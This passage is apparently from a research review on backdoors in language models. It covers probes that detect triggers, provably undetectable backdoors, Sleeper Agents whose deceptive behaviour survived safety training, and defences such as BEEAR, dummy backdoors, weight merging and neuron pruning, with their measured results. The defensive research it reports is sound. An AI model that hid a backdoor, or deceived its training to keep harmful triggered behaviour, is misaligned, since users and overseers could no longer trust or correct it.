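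The programme also tested whether linear probes on 40 backdoored language models could predict if a prompt would produce the attacker's output. In one version of the test, some clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.935, and performance usually levelled off after the fourth layer.

The probes' AUROC depended most on the position of the attacker's output in the training examples, averaging 0.998 when the output came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The probes learned from prompts with known triggers, so they could monitor a model after someone finds its trigger but would not find an unknown one. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep part of it.

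### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In their example, a bank pays a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details.

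One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which only the key's owner can produce but anyone can verify. If the signature scheme is secure and the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. This guarantee does not apply if the bank can inspect the weights.

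A stronger result holds even if the bank has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers certain models that compute randomly chosen features and fit a simple classifier to them, which is an example of the linear regime. The firm follows the agreed training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that hide a backdoor. To tell these from genuine random numbers, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. In one version, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

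The stronger proof does not cover transformers trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other training methods as an open question. Neither construction describes ordinary data poisoning, because someone who plants documents on the web does not choose the developer's random numbers or edit the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures.

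### What data poisoning can hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning cannot give an attacker the same kind of protection. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, to plant a backdoor that recognises new triggers with 95% accuracy. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for a defender with such examples to learn.

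The proof assumes that:

- the secret rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples
- the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor
- the defender has the weights and knows the training method.

Kaneko tested this with four language models and lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor activated when the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply the numbers by secret weights, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the accuracy on new lists is shown in the table, and guessing gives 50%.

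| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models were 82% to 87% accurate on their training examples, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule.

The proof does not help a defender who has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried to find examples by running PICCOLO's search on backdoors that required one to ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the results were as useful as correctly labelled examples. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000. Kaneko also gave the search the attacker's exact output, which a defender with an unfamiliar model would not know.

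## Sleeper Agents and later work: removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A defender who cannot find a trigger can still try to train the backdoor away. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the study that produced the models of that name, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would do this. They applied three standard methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers
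- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them.

The backdoors persisted through all three, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They persisted even after the researchers used distillation to remove the written reasoning.

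Linear probes can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, which suggests that pushing the model's internal vectors in the opposite direction might prevent the misbehavior. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Directions built from the questions in Anthropic's probe study worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who already knew the trigger would have little need for this method.

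### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Training changes a weight only if the change would reduce the error on the training examples. In the stop-sign example, clean signs contain no yellow, so fine-tuning on them doesn't change the backdoored classifier's weight on yellow. Similarly, if a neuron outputs zero on clean text, its outgoing weights don't affect the clean error, so fine-tuning on clean text doesn't change them.

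*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that backdoored neurons tend to get stuck in this way during fine-tuning, especially when the attacker edited the weights directly. But the outcome varies a lot between attacks. In the paper's tests on Llama-2 with an emotion-classification task, fine-tuning cut one attack's success rate from 76.1% to 0.3% and left another, CBA, at 100%. CBA activates only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt.

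Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the method. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) found that LoRA training on clean data is notably bad at removing backdoors, mainly because its changes are far weaker than the pretrained weights and poorly aligned with the directions that matter for the clean task. They found that low rank is not the main reason.

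### Where the link between trigger and output is stored

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, looked for the part of a network that links the trigger to the attacker's output. They poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, then undid some of the weight changes this caused.

| Weight changes undone or moved | Backdoor |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention | still works |
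| All changes to the MLPs | gone |
| MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers | still works |
| MLP changes in 12 or more consecutive layers | gone |
| Both attention and MLP changes in the same four to six layers | gone |
| MLP changes shuffled between layers | still works |

Li and Kim conclude that the MLPs store many copies of the link and that attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal. This fits the experiments in which disabling a few attention heads stopped most of an attack. Undoing the poisoned changes leaves the original heads in place, and those can still carry the signal. Their conclusion may also help explain why the head-wise repair that worked well on BERT left more of the backdoor in larger models.

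*Representational Inertia* (2026) found similar redundancy in another Llama-2 model. It replaced the internal vectors at one layer with those of a clean model and let the remaining backdoored layers finish the calculation. The trigger's success rate fell steadily as the replacement moved deeper, and came close to zero only past about 70% of the network's depth. When the replacement was made earlier, the later layers could evidently restore much of the backdoor's effect by themselves.

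### BEEAR and latent adversarial training

BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, assumes that different triggers shift a model's internal vectors in a similar direction. The defender can then search for the shift instead of the trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, describe two alternating steps:

1. Add a vector δ to the output of a middle layer, and adjust δ until the model begins its answers to harmful requests with "Sure".
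2. Keep δ in place and adjust the model's weights until it gives safe answers anyway.

This is a form of latent adversarial training, in which the search changes internal vectors instead of the text of the prompt. Vectors can change gradually, so the search may reach the state that a trigger would produce without finding the trigger. It may also reach a state that no text would produce, and training against that state could damage the model without affecting the backdoor.

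Iwahana and colleagues compared BEEAR with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. One of these defences, CROW, trains the model to keep the vectors in neighbouring layers similar when the input embeddings change slightly. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then a score from 0 to 10 for the quality of the model's ordinary answers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations.

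| Defence | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% / 5.30 | 92.9% / 5.21 | 77.8% / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% / 5.40 | 87.9% / 5.44 | 24.2% / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.8% / 5.16 | 90.9% / 5.31 | 76.8% / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% / 1.59 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 16.2% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% / 5.44 | 7.1% / 5.42 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but left the model barely usable. The researchers ran its official code with mostly untuned settings, so a better configuration might do less harm. BEEAR looked stronger in tests by Chen and colleagues, where it cut the average success rate of direct weight-editing attacks to 9.1%, though attacks with several triggers, or with topics as triggers, still succeeded 30.4% of the time. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competing defence.

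### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

The last row of the table shows the method Iwahana and colleagues propose. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and the same kind of behaviour as the suspected one, and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the known trigger. If the two backdoors rely on shared mechanisms in the model, this second round of training should weaken both.

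To test that assumption, the researchers averaged the change each trigger made to the internal vectors over 50 prompts, then compared the directions of these average changes. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style, still had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

Suppose the unknown trigger moves a vector by (3, 1) and the dummy trigger moves it by (3, −1). The cosine similarity of the two changes is 0.8. If the harmful behaviour depends on the first coordinate, then training the model to ignore the dummy trigger's change to that coordinate also disables the unknown trigger.

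The similarity might arise only because both triggers lead to similar answers. To check this, the researchers compared the triggers with a jailbreak string from GCG, an existing method for finding strings that get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. On 16 prompts where all three produced closely matching answers, the two backdoor triggers were still more similar to each other than either was to the jailbreak string. The sample is small, but the result supports the idea that the triggers share a mechanism.

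Planting and removing the dummy took less than nine minutes on one graphics card for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the defender mixed the dummy examples into the original training, the method also worked on three unknown backdoors at once and on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The method sometimes reduced ordinary performance. When the defender started from a finished Mistral-7B model, the model's MT-Bench score fell from around 4.6 to 4.1.

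The measure of attack success is crude because it counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. In all nine backdoored models, rewriting harmful requests in a biblical style got past refusals 72% to 86% of the time before the defender had planted anything, regardless of the attacker's trigger. Some of the measured success of style triggers may therefore come from the rewriting itself. The results for the random string are easier to interpret, but each comes from a single run with 99 prompts.

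The main limitation is that the defender must know what the backdoor does. To remove an unknown backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the researchers tried a dummy backdoor that made it insult users. The table shows the unknown backdoor's success rate.

| Model | Before removing the dummy | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% |

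*Backdoor Collapse* proposes Locphylax, a defence that also plants known triggers and then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41%, with ordinary performance within 0.5% of the original.

### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Lethe, a defence by Chen and colleagues, doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the behaviour it triggers. It is meant for customers who pay an outside firm to fine-tune a model. These customers still have the original pretrained model and a small amount of clean training data, so they can fine-tune a clean model of the same size as the suspect one and merge the two models' weights.

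The simplest merge is a weighted average,

merged weights = t × clean weights + (1 − t) × suspect weights,

where t is between 0 and 1. In the stop-sign example, the clean score is 4r − 1 and the backdoored score is 4r − 5y − 1. With t at one half, the merged score is 4r − 2.5y − 1, which gives the stop sign with the yellow sticker 0.65 instead of −0.1. The sign is a stop sign again, and clean signs score exactly as before. Lethe normally uses a variant that moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

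The second part of Lethe picks out keywords in the prompt, looks up their definitions in a dictionary database and adds the definitions to the prompt, to draw attention away from the trigger. The table gives some of the results for both parts together. DTBA uses topics or scenarios spread over a conversation as its trigger.

| Model and task | Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
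|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, emotions in tweets | CBA | 100% | 3.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| Llama-2, film reviews | CBA | 100% | 6.6% | 91.4% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), conversation | DTBA | 75% | 16% | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), conversation | AutoPoison | 5% | 0% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-2, writing code | VPI | 29% | 4% | 12.8% | 11.6% |

Most of the reduction in attack success comes from merging. For CBA on the emotion task, merging alone reduced attack success on Llama-2 to 12.9%, while definitions alone left it at 98.2%. An attacker who expected the merge could subtract a clean model's weights in advance, but this raised the final success rate only from 3.1% to 15.3%.

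Training the clean model took 20 to 35 minutes and used about 10% of the clean data. A customer who can do this could also use the clean model instead of the suspect one, so merging is worthwhile only if the suspect model learned something useful that the clean one did not learn from its smaller dataset. Lethe is also less help to someone who downloads a model and has no trustworthy earlier version of it.

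### Damping the neurons that respond to the trigger

DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, first searches for a substitute trigger, a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to harmless ones. It uses this criterion because a trigger makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model, and it keeps strings that succeed often enough.

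It then compares each MLP neuron's average activation with and without the string. For Llama-2, it flags a neuron if the string raises its activation by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A rise from 10 to 11.5 doesn't qualify, because it is only 15%. In some parts of the MLP, it also flags neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough margin. Finally, it multiplies the weights of the flagged neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small factor.

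The table gives average success rates over four attacks. The last two columns show the results for the strings the search found and for the attackers' original triggers.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP, found strings | DeCNIP, original triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
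| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.01% | 0.2% |

On Llama-2-70B, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The models kept about 97% of their scores on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. Both results depend on the damping factor. A very small one severely damaged ordinary performance, while a large one left the backdoor working. The paper gives the standard value as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

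Safety fine-tuning, which is simpler, was already enough for three of the five models. DeCNIP's advantage is mainly on the two smaller Llama models.

Most of the strings the search found looked like gibberish and had little connection with the original triggers. The search is modelled on GCG, which can also find such strings in models nobody has tampered with. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and some of the flagged neurons may belong to the model's ordinary refusal system. The defence also needs harmful requests to search with, so it would not find a backdoor like Gaperon's, which only changes the language.

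### Disabling backdoors before they fire

In November 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report whose title means "Your AI may be mined", described three ways to disable a backdoor before anyone uses it. The third is a repair method by Li and Kim, which builds on their finding about MLPs. It requires neither the trigger nor a clean reference model:

1. Make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each.
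2. Train a matching set of copies on the same clean data without the planted backdoors.
3. Subtract the weights of each clean copy from those of its backdoored partner. What remains is roughly the effect of the poison.
4. Find the components that change consistently across all the pairs, then remove or reset the corresponding ones in the suspect model.
5. Fine-tune briefly to restore fluency.

The subtraction cancels changes that any fine-tuning would cause, and comparing several pairs filters out changes specific to one trigger. Li and Kim report that the method consistently removed backdoors that made the model change the tone of its answers, refuse requests or insert code, while preserving its ordinary abilities.

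Li and Kim argue that the shared components link triggers to behaviour of any kind. The failed test with the insulting dummy suggests that these components can depend on the behaviour. Their illustrative example doesn't settle the question, because the attacker's backdoor and the four planted ones all produce insults. *Plato's Form* (2026) also compares pairs of clean and backdoored models, but it does so in advance to build a library of typical backdoor changes, then suppresses whatever matches them in a submitted model.

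The first method in Antipov's report removes the directions in a LoRA adapter through which the backdoor acts. It reduced attack success from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studies a similar projection and when the suppressed backdoor can become active again. Its procedure adds each of six suffixes, which are known or guessed triggers, to each of 12 ordinary prompts. In each part of the adapter, it then finds the main direction in which the 72 outputs differ from those without a suffix. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the adapter's directions layer by layer, which takes less than 20 seconds per adapter.

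The second method in the report works during training. It adds several specialised blocks to the model, steers the backdoor into one of them and switches that block off before release. In most tests across four model families, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) also trains adapters so that their parts are easier to separate. Removing the parts responsible for the backdoor stopped it on at least 99.9% of new prompts. Neither approach helps someone who receives a model that an attacker trained in the usual way.

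### What the tests cover

All the main defences need access to weights, but they differ in what else the defender must have.

| Defence | Must the defender know the behaviour? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | yes | examples of safe answers |
| Dummy backdoor | yes | about 600 training examples |
| DeCNIP | yes, compliance with harmful requests | 50 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts |
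| Lethe | no | original pretrained model and clean task data |
| Li and Kim's method | no, according to its authors | data to train several pairs of copies |

Researchers often test defences with triggers from the same small set, even when the defender is not told the trigger. The same invented word is the attacker's trigger in the DeCNIP tests and in Li and Kim's illustration, and the defender's dummy trigger in the experiments by Iwahana and colleagues. Good results on such triggers are weak evidence that a defence would work against an attacker who chooses a trigger to defeat it.

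Most of the backdoors also come from LoRA training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that BackdoorLLM, a widely used benchmark, uses LoRA for all its data-poisoning attacks, whereas Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned every weight. Full fine-tuning can spread a backdoor over many more directions than a LoRA update, which is confined to a few. The dummy defence still worked in a test with full fine-tuning, leaving attack success rates of 2% to 6%, but that model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

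Some tests include an attack called "SleeperAgent", but the name can mislead. In the DeCNIP tests, the attack uses a phrase about the year to make a model comply with harmful requests, not write insecure code, and it does not reproduce the safety training that the original backdoors survived.

Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers, so classification accuracy alone is weak evidence that a repaired language model still works well.

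None of these defences was tested on a backdoor learned in pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that such backdoors can survive clean post-training in command-line agents. The earlier repairs of Pythia and Gaperon largely worked, but Souly and colleagues had to know the backdoor's output, and Antoun and colleagues had to know the trigger. A dummy backdoor planted by brief fine-tuning may share fewer internal mechanisms with a backdoor learned among trillions of tokens than with another fine-tuned one. Researchers could test this on Gaperon, whose triggers are known and harmless.
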